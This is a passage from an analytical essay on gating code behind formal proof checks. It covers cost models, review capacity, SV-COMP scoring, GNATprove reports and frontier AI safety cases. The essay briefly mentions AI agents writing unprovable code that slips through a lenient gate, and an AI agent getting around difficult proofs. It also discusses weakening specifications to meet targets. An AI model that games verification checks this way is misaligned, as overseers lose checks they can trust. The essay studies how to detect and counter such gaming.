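That ratio is well below 1, but it is based on just 26 timeouts, and two thirds of the programs were faulty, a rate no team would accept in its own code. The study also reports timeouts on some programs with no complex or unusual features.

Two other results suggest few faults. With a larger budget, Kolyakov and colleagues settled 52 maintained checks and found no violations. CBMC's bounded runs found no overflow in the 54 control programs that ESBMC left undecided. With samples this small, either result is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6%.

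A case from Yin and colleagues suggests the opposite. For one task in the web framework Django, a checker written by the AI model Kimi K3 judged 9 of 15 submissions correctly and timed out on the other 6, five of which were faulty. Checkers written by two other models judged all 15 correctly, and the cause of the timeouts isn't clear from the records. A checker that runs the submitted code can time out because a fault makes the code hang, which can't happen with a solver that only reasons about the code.

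Some timeouts carry almost no information about the code. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) traces three of them to a period when the machine was running slowly. Successful runs within ten minutes of the three took a median of 568 seconds, compared with 256 seconds for other successful runs, and the three samples that timed out had nothing obvious in common. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) describes correct translated programs that failed their tests because the time limits had been set for the original language. A limit that suits optimised C++ can be too short for the same algorithm in Python.

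Solvers also time out on easy, true statements. *Quokka* (2025) used language models to propose loop invariants to help a verifier, and examined 50 timeouts by hand. In one, the model had correctly proposed that two variables are equal at a certain line. This was trivial to prove, but the solver didn't finish.

A team should therefore estimate the chance of a fault separately for each cause. In the example, a change whose check stopped because the machine failed still has the original 1% chance of a fault, since only causes that depend on the code can change that estimate.

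Translation validation, which checks whether a translated function behaves like the original, could supply better numbers. *MatchFixAgent* (2025) compares an AI-based validator with the validators of two earlier systems, AlphaTrans and Skel. The earlier validators reached a verdict on 56.6% and 87.5% of their function pairs, and the new one on 99.7%. Anyone with the full results, not just these rates, could count how many of the pairs left undecided by the earlier validators were found to differ by the new one, though somebody would have to check the AI's verdicts too. A second tool also has to produce enough answers. In *The Illusion of Safety*, the sanitizers gave no result for 44% of the programs.

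A team can measure the ratio on its own code by following a random sample of undecided changes until someone proves or refutes each one. If the true fault rates are 2% for undecided changes and 1% for the rest, the team needs about 2,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Following that many takes a long time, so most teams will have to work with a range of plausible ratios.

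### The expected cost of shipping, blocking and reviewing

Let *p* be the probability that an undecided change is faulty and *L* the harm if a fault ships. *D* is the cost of delaying a sound change, *R* the cost of one review, and *m* the share of faulty changes that reviewers miss. The average cost per undecided change is then:

- *pL* for shipping, because only faulty changes do harm
- (1 − *p*)*D* for blocking, because only the sound changes should have shipped
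- *R* + *pmL* for review, if reviewers pass all sound code.

Take an invented case with *p* = 2%, *D* = $2,000, *R* = $300 and *m* = 30%.

| Harm if a fault ships | Ship | Review | Block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | $400 | $420 | $1,960 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $900 | $1,960 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $3,300 | $1,960 |

Shipping is cheapest in the first row, but only by $20. Review is cheapest in the second row and blocking in the third. Shipping and review cost the same when *L* = *R* / (*p*(1 − *m*)), which is about $21,400. Review and blocking cost the same when *L* = ((1 − *p*)*D* − *R*) / (*pm*), which is about $277,000. A company should therefore want different rules for a page layout and for payment code, even if the verifier and fault rate are the same for both.

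Review is not always the best choice somewhere in the middle. The two crossover points leave a gap between them only if

*R* < (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)*D*.

In the example, the right-hand side is $1,372, above the $300 cost of a review. If reviewers missed 90% of faults instead of 30%, it would fall to $196, and review would never be cheapest, whatever the harm.

### Chow's rule

Engineers building machines to read printed characters faced a similar choice. A machine could guess at a smudged letter or decline and leave it to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in papers of 1957 and 1970. If all errors are equally bad, the machine should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. If some errors are worse than others, it should take whichever action has the lowest expected loss.

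Chow assigns a fixed cost to declining to decide, which fits a reviewer who makes no mistakes. With such a reviewer and *L* = $100,000, the gate should ship code when *p* is below *R*/*L* = 0.3%, block it when *p* is above 1 − *R*/*D* = 85%, and otherwise send it to review. If the reviewer misses 30% of faults, the gate should send code to review only when *p* is between 0.43% and 5.3%, because each missed fault still costs $100,000.

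The band is also useful to a team that doesn't know *p* exactly. At this level of harm, review is cheapest whether *p* is 1% or 4%, so the team can choose review without knowing which is right. But if *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the team can't tell whether review or blocking is cheaper.

A solver returns "unknown" without accounting for the chance of an error, so the result is not a refusal in Chow's sense. The gate has to apply Chow's rule afterwards, using its own estimate of *p*.

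### Where the calculation breaks down

Many small losses can have the same average cost as one loss that ends the company. Suppose *p* is 0.1%, a fault would cost $50 million and a delay $20,000, with *R* and *m* as before. Review costs $15,300 on average and blocking $19,980, so a team following the formula would choose review. But over 500 such changes, there is about a 14% chance that at least one faulty change gets past the reviewers. A company with $10 million in the bank would be risking bankruptcy to save about $4,700 per change. For harm that it could not survive or undo, such as an injury, a team should first set a limit on the probability of that harm, then compare costs only among the policies that stay within the limit.

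The cost of delay also differs from change to change. If delaying an urgent security fix costs $50,000 a day, a week's delay makes *D* $350,000. Blocking then costs $343,000 on average, while shipping costs $10,000 even if a fault in the fix would do $500,000 of harm. Review costs $3,300 by the formula, which leaves out the time a change waits for a reviewer. Half a day's wait would add $25,000, making shipping the cheapest choice.

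The formulas also treat *p* as fixed, although the code's authors respond to the policy. In the first row of the table, shipping is the cheapest policy. If AI agents learn that code the verifier can't analyse gets through, *p* might rise from 2% to 10%. Shipping would then be the most expensive policy, at $2,000 per undecided change, compared with $1,800 for blocking and $900 for review. The number of undecided changes would probably rise too. The formula for blocking also leaves out any incentive that blocking gives authors to write provable code. A team should estimate *p* again some months after it changes its rule.

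### Whether reviewers have the time

Review is attractive in the model because a reviewer who catches 70% of faults costs $300. The best evidence on whether companies can still get that quality of review at that price is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company supplied data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

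The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%. A smaller share got any human review, so silent approvals rose from a little over half of human-reviewed pull requests to about 70%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and nearly all the extra reviews were silent approvals. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval.

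He and colleagues didn't count the faults that reviewers missed, so the study gives no value for *m*. A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it carefully. Reverts and follow-up fixes did not increase, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and pushed their use hard, so its reviewers may have had to handle a larger increase than most.

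The same data help estimate the size of an escalation queue. In April 2026, the average active developer at this company opened 44 pull requests. For a team of 100, an undecided rate of 5% would mean about 220 extra reviews a month, or $66,000 at $300 each. At the 60% rate that ESBMC had on unprepared C++ programs, the team would have about 2,650 extra reviews a month, costing about $800,000. Reviewers who were already approving half of all changes without comment would probably handle 220 extra reviews badly and be unable to handle 2,650.

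Open-source projects show a similar decline in review, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it comes mainly from a few very active people. The contributors most likely to fill an escalation queue are those the study calls fleet operators, who apparently run many AI agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

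*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. Two thirds of them came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and these got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A gate that counts a merge as a completed review would have *m* = 100% for such changes.

Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of survey respondents had used it to understand a pull request. This may lower *R*, but *m* goes up if the reviewer's AI system misreads the code in the same way as the one that wrote it. Only 13% had used AI to decide which pull requests to review first. A list of undecided checks could help reviewers decide this with almost no extra work, provided it stays short.

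### Alert fatigue and bypassed gates

When *p* is 2%, a conscientious reviewer finds on average one fault in every 50 undecided changes, and a batch of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. People who keep finding nothing tend to stop looking. No good measurements of this effect exist for proof gates. The nearest evidence is that Facebook's developers ignored Infer's nightly reports, though the timing of the reports played a part as well as their volume.

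Blocking has its own way of failing, because frustrated people go around the gate, as zerocopy's developers did by disabling slow proofs. If a share *b* of blocked changes ships anyway, without review or delay, blocking costs

(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)*D* + *bpL*.

In the $500,000 row, where blocking was cheapest, this exceeds the cost of review once *b* passes one in six. A strict gate that people often bypass can therefore cost more than a lenient one they follow. A team can estimate *b* by comparing the code running in production with the code the gate approved.

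### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had a series of outages in early March 2026, and accounts of the causes conflict. None of the accounts mentions a proof check, so they are evidence about harm, approvals and bypassing, but not about undecided results.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents at Amazon in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to that report, an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki,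 and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

The approval rules are also in dispute. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details* reports, from a Business Insider account of internal documents, that for 90 days engineers working on about 335 systems that directly affect customers would need two people to review each change and have to use a formal documentation and approval tool. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* quotes Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, on adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

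Both accounts can be true if the rules depend on which system a change affects and not on whether AI helped write it. In the model's terms, Amazon would then be paying for two reviews where *L* is high. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, together they miss 9%. At $500,000 of harm, double review would cost $1,500 per undecided change, less than the $1,960 for blocking. But independence is an optimistic assumption. If the second reviewer catches only a third of the faults the first missed, double review costs $2,600 and blocking is cheaper.

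Amazon had responded similarly to an earlier incident. The Financial Times linked a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, which it said could have happened with any tool. It then made peer review mandatory for production access.

*L* is hard to estimate in advance, as the reported losses show. According to the documents that NDTV describes, Amazon lost 120,000 orders in the outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in the one on 5 March. At an assumed $5 per lost order, that is $600,000 and $31.5 million. The documents attribute the larger outage to a production change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process. If so, a second reviewer would have helped only if Amazon had also stopped changes from skipping that process.

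## What decision makers should be told

The people who approve a release may never see the log of proof checks, so their decision depends on how someone summarises it. Suppose a release has 1,000 obligations, and the verifier proves 900, refutes 10 and leaves 90 undecided. All of these statements are true:

- 98.9% of decided checks passed.
- 90% of obligations are proved.
- Only 1% of checks failed.
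- As many as 10% of the obligations may be false.

The first figure, 900 ÷ 910, leaves out the 90 undecided results. It implies that about 11 in 1,000 obligations are false, but the number could be anywhere from 10 to 100. The 90% figure counts the undecided results, but it doesn't show whether the other 100 obligations are known faults or timeouts on sound code. Neither figure shows whether the undecided obligations affect a page layout or customers' money.

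To decide whether the current release can ship, a release manager needs to know which proof obligations are open, how much harm each could do and who has accepted the risk. A safety board sets the rules for later releases, so it needs to see trends. An auditor needs to trace every number back to the record of a specific check on a specific version of the code.

### GNATprove's summary table

GNATprove, the Ada verifier, starts its results file with a summary table. AdaCore gives an example in its current documentation, condensed here.

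| Kind of check | Total | Proved | Justified | Unproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data and flow dependencies | 509 | 509 | 0 | 0 |
| Initialization | 693 | 692 | 1 | 0 |
| Run-time checks | 474 | 458 | 16 | 0 |
| Assertions | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Functional contracts | 304 | 302 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2,025 | 2,006 | 19 | 0 |

"Justified" means that a developer has added an annotation accepting the check without a proof, which is a kind of waiver. A manager who reads only "0 unproved" would miss 19 checks that GNATprove did not prove. *Proving and writing SPARK proofs*, from the small open-source project adacovex, prevents this mistake by defining the "honest" proved count as the total minus both the justified and the unproved checks.

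The breakdown by kind of check is useful too. Justified checks are 1% of the total but 3.4% of the run-time checks, which cover errors such as overflows and division by zero. The overall figure is low because 1,201 of the 2,025 checks concern how data moves through the program, and GNATprove settles those with a simpler analysis.

GNATprove gives the cause of an unproved check in the message for that check, not in the table. The cause may be that the provers reached a limit on time, steps or memory, or that they "gave up". Messages also have a severity of low, medium or high, but this does not measure harm. For example, GNATprove can raise the severity from medium to high after confirming that a counterexample points to a real problem.

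The Unproved column in GNATprove's results file doesn't show every gap. If an error stops GNATprove from analysing part of the program, the file reports this further down. The Justified column counts only checks justified by annotations, so a check that relies on an assumption added by the developer counts as proved. The file also omits the tool's version and settings unless the user asks for a header, and an auditor can't repeat the run without them.

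### How SV-COMP scores "unknown"

The annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, runs verifiers on programs for which the organisers have an expected verdict. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe 36,402 tasks with C programs, each limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. The scoring scheme has been the same since 2021.

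| Verifier's result | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Correct proof | +2 |
| Correct report of a violation | +1 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| False alarm | −16 |
| Wrong proof | −32 |

These scores discourage guessing. A verifier that is right with probability *q* when it claims a proof gains points on average only if 2*q* − 32(1 − *q*) > 0, which requires *q* to be above 16/17, or about 94%. The condition for reporting a violation, *q* − 16(1 − *q*) > 0, gives the same threshold. In many categories, even a correct answer scores no points unless a separate tool confirms the evidence the verifier supplies.

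A verifier's total score can hide a serious error. If a correct proof earns 2 points, an unknown earns 0 and a wrong proof loses 32, a verifier with 40 correct proofs and 60 unknowns scores 80 on 100 tasks. A verifier with 56 correct proofs, 43 unknowns and one wrong proof gets the same score. A gate that used the second verifier would sometimes ship faulty code as proved. The score also hides why results are undecided. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* for 2024 counts crashes, timeouts and running out of memory as "unknown", along with cases the tool can't decide. SV-COMP's results page gives processor time only for successful runs.

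A company can use SV-COMP's scores to choose a verifier, but it can't score its own releases this way because it doesn't know the right answers in advance. SV-COMP divides each category's score by its number of tasks before combining categories, so a large category of easy tasks can't outweigh a small one of hard tasks. A release report can still guard against the same problem by giving separate figures for each kind of property.

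### Inconclusive evidence in AI safety cases

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, face a similar question when the evidence about a whole model is inconclusive. Some are adopting safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument, so inconclusive evidence counts against deployment, as it does under a fail-closed policy.

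OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

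OpenAI's clearest rule for undecided evidence concerns security alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the default is to block. Under the September guidelines, the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report.

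The same guidelines would give each of several senior reviewers a veto, so one person who finds the evidence inconclusive could stop a run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for deployment in a similar way. An advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

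Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors working with OpenAI, has promised to publish its limitations, "including questions we couldn't assess", as thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A proof report could copy this promise directly. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding that rests on employee discussions, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

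The team should decide what an undecided or timed-out proof check leads to before anyone sees the results, because a manager under commercial pressure can sign a waiver. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises a similar concern about a proposal that a company must halt if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements and companies would probably carry on with a stamp of approval. Proof gates are less exposed to this problem because a timeout is a recorded fact rather than an auditor's judgement, but they can still be waived.

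Official bodies have so far left such rules to developers. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements.

### A one-page sample report

The following report uses invented numbers for release 41 of a payment service. It opens with the conclusion: "Do not ship yet. The verifier refuted 10 obligations, and 7 high-severity obligations are undecided and have no waiver."

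| Line | Release 41 | Decision it informs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected obligations | 1,000 (996 in release 40, plus 8 added, minus 4 removed) | Whether to accept the removals |
| Proved in full | 900 | Which obligations need no further work |
| Refuted | 10 (3 high severity, 5 medium, 2 low) | What to fix before shipping |
| Undecided | 90 (10 high severity, 30 medium, 50 low) | Whether to hold the release |
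| Possible false obligations | 10 to 100 | Whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable |
| Action on undecided cases | 7 blocked, 21 in a further check until Friday, 12 waived, 50 let through | Who still has to act |
| Releases affected | 9 of the last 20 had a high-severity undecided result | Whether to change the code, the verifier or the policy |
| Effect of the last verifier upgrade | 80 undecided in release 37 with the old version, 83 with the new one | Whether to keep the upgrade |
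| Trend since the upgrade | 83, 85, 88 and 90 undecided in releases 38 to 41 | Whether to look for a cause |
| Disabled checks | 12, including 3 disabled since release 40 | Which checks to restore |

The second table breaks down the 90 undecided results. Severity means the harm that could follow if the property is false. Someone other than the code's author should set the severity before the check runs, so that no one is tempted to lower it after a timeout.

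| Cause | High | Medium | Low | Total | Decision it informs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget exhausted | 4 | 14 | 22 | 40 | Whether to pay for longer runs or another solver |
| Search finished without a proof | 3 | 7 | 8 | 18 | Whether to assign someone to write lemmas |
| Unsupported construct or parse error | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 | Whether to edit the code or change the verifier |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Whether to rerun before deciding anything |
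| Check never run | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | Who must restore the disabled checks |

The company in this example blocks high-severity cases unless someone signs a waiver. It sends medium-severity cases to a further check and lets low-severity ones through. The page lists the three high-severity waivers because the release manager has to decide whether to rely on each one.

| Waived obligation | Reason and temporary protection | Owner | Expires |
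| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A refund never exceeds the payment | Timeout; the program refuses larger refunds as it runs | Head of payments | 15 January |
| Session keys never reach the log | Unsupported code; two engineers reviewed it | Head of security | 8 January |
| Ledger totals always balance | No proof found; a nightly job compares the totals | Head of finance systems | 22 January |

An attached list gives the action taken on each of the 90 cases and the other nine waivers. The report should also give the exact versions of the code, specification and tools so an auditor can reproduce the counts.

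### Waivers and disabled checks

A waiver needs an owner with the authority to accept the risk of harm. For the refund rule, this might be the head of payments, who would answer for the losses, rather than the engineer whose change is late. When the waiver expires, the gate should treat the obligation as undecided again. The waiver should also end early if the code or specification it covers changes, because the owner accepted the risk of a particular version.

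Existing tools supply only part of such a record. For checks that stay unproved, AdaCore's listed options include annotating the code and reviewing the check manually. The team can record the result of a manual review by storing GNATprove's output under version control. The version history then shows who accepted the check and when, but the team has to add and enforce the expiry date.

Disabled checks need a similar record, because disabling a check can have the same effect as waiving it. adacovex's *Proof Records* lists the units the project keeps outside the proof, with a reason for each. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* is stricter. It requires another engineer to review Ada code that has proof analysis switched off and confirm that it meets the assumptions on which the proofs of the surrounding code depend.

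### Triggers for action

A report is more likely to change a decision if the team has agreed in advance which numbers require action. The table applies one possible set of triggers to release 41.

| Trigger | Action | Release 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any refuted obligation | Block until fixed and rerun | 10, so block |
| Any high-severity undecided result without a waiver | Block | 7, so block |
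| More than 1% of expected checks never ran or hit an infrastructure failure | Repair the pipeline before relying on the other figures | 1.6%, so repair |
| An upgrade adds more than 10% to the undecided count on the same code | Postpone the upgrade | 3.75%, so keep it |
| Three rises in a row with the same tools | Ask for an explanation | 83, 85, 88, 90, so ask |
| A waiver comes up for a third term | Someone outside the team decides | None |

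The thresholds are judgements. A team whose faults are easy to reverse might accept 3% of checks not running, while a maker of medical devices might accept none. Each team can start from its estimates of the harm that a fault or a delay would cause, then adjust the thresholds if people start ignoring the triggers.

Some triggers will also go off by chance. If the counts from four releases varied independently and were all different, they would come out in rising order one time in 24. Decision makers should therefore respond to a rise by asking what caused it rather than by imposing a penalty.

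### When the undecided rate becomes a target

Suppose the safety board now tells the team to cut its undecided rate from 9% to 5%. The team could prove 40 of the 90 undecided obligations, which might take months, or delete 43 of them in an afternoon. Deleting them would leave 47 undecided out of 957, a rate of 4.9%, and raise the share proved from 90% to 94% without removing any faults from the code.

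The deleted properties could include some of the most valuable ones. A team that deletes whatever is hard to prove might keep "no payment is charged twice" but lose "every payment eventually completes". AI provers had more difficulty proving the second kind of claim in tests by Strelbytska and colleagues.

Deletion is easier to spot than some other ways of meeting a target. Developers can also add trivial obligations, weaken a specification until its proof is vacuous, or annotate a check so that it moves from GNATprove's Unproved column to its Justified column. Zerocopy's developers and Philipp's AI agent got around slow or difficult proofs without a target to meet, and a target would give people another reason to do so.

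One countermeasure is to put someone outside the team in charge of the list of properties and require their approval for every removal or weakening. Another is to track a fixed set of obligations and count any that disappear as undecided. In the example, the team would then still have 90 undecided out of 1,000 after deleting 43.

Neither of these reliably detects a specification that was too weak from the start. To find one, the team can plant known faults in copies of the code and run the verifier on them. If the verifier refutes an obligation for a faulty copy, the specification covers that fault. If the result is undecided, the gate's policy for undecided results applies. But if the verifier proves every obligation, the specification misses the fault, and the gate would let the same mistake through in real code. Decision makers should see the number of planted faults that pass this way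 alongside any target for the undecided rate.

The board can also choose a target that is harder for teams to meet just by deleting properties, such as how long high-severity cases stay open, with waived and disabled cases still counted as open. Incentives for individuals need the same care. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's guidelines would make the leaders of a training run answerable for its safety case and for responding to incidents, including in their performance reviews. Managers responsible for a proof gate could similarly be reviewed on whether they investigated each serious undecided case before its deadline. A manager who reports 90 undecided results, each with an owner, should be rated higher than one who reports none and can't explain what happened to the hard properties.
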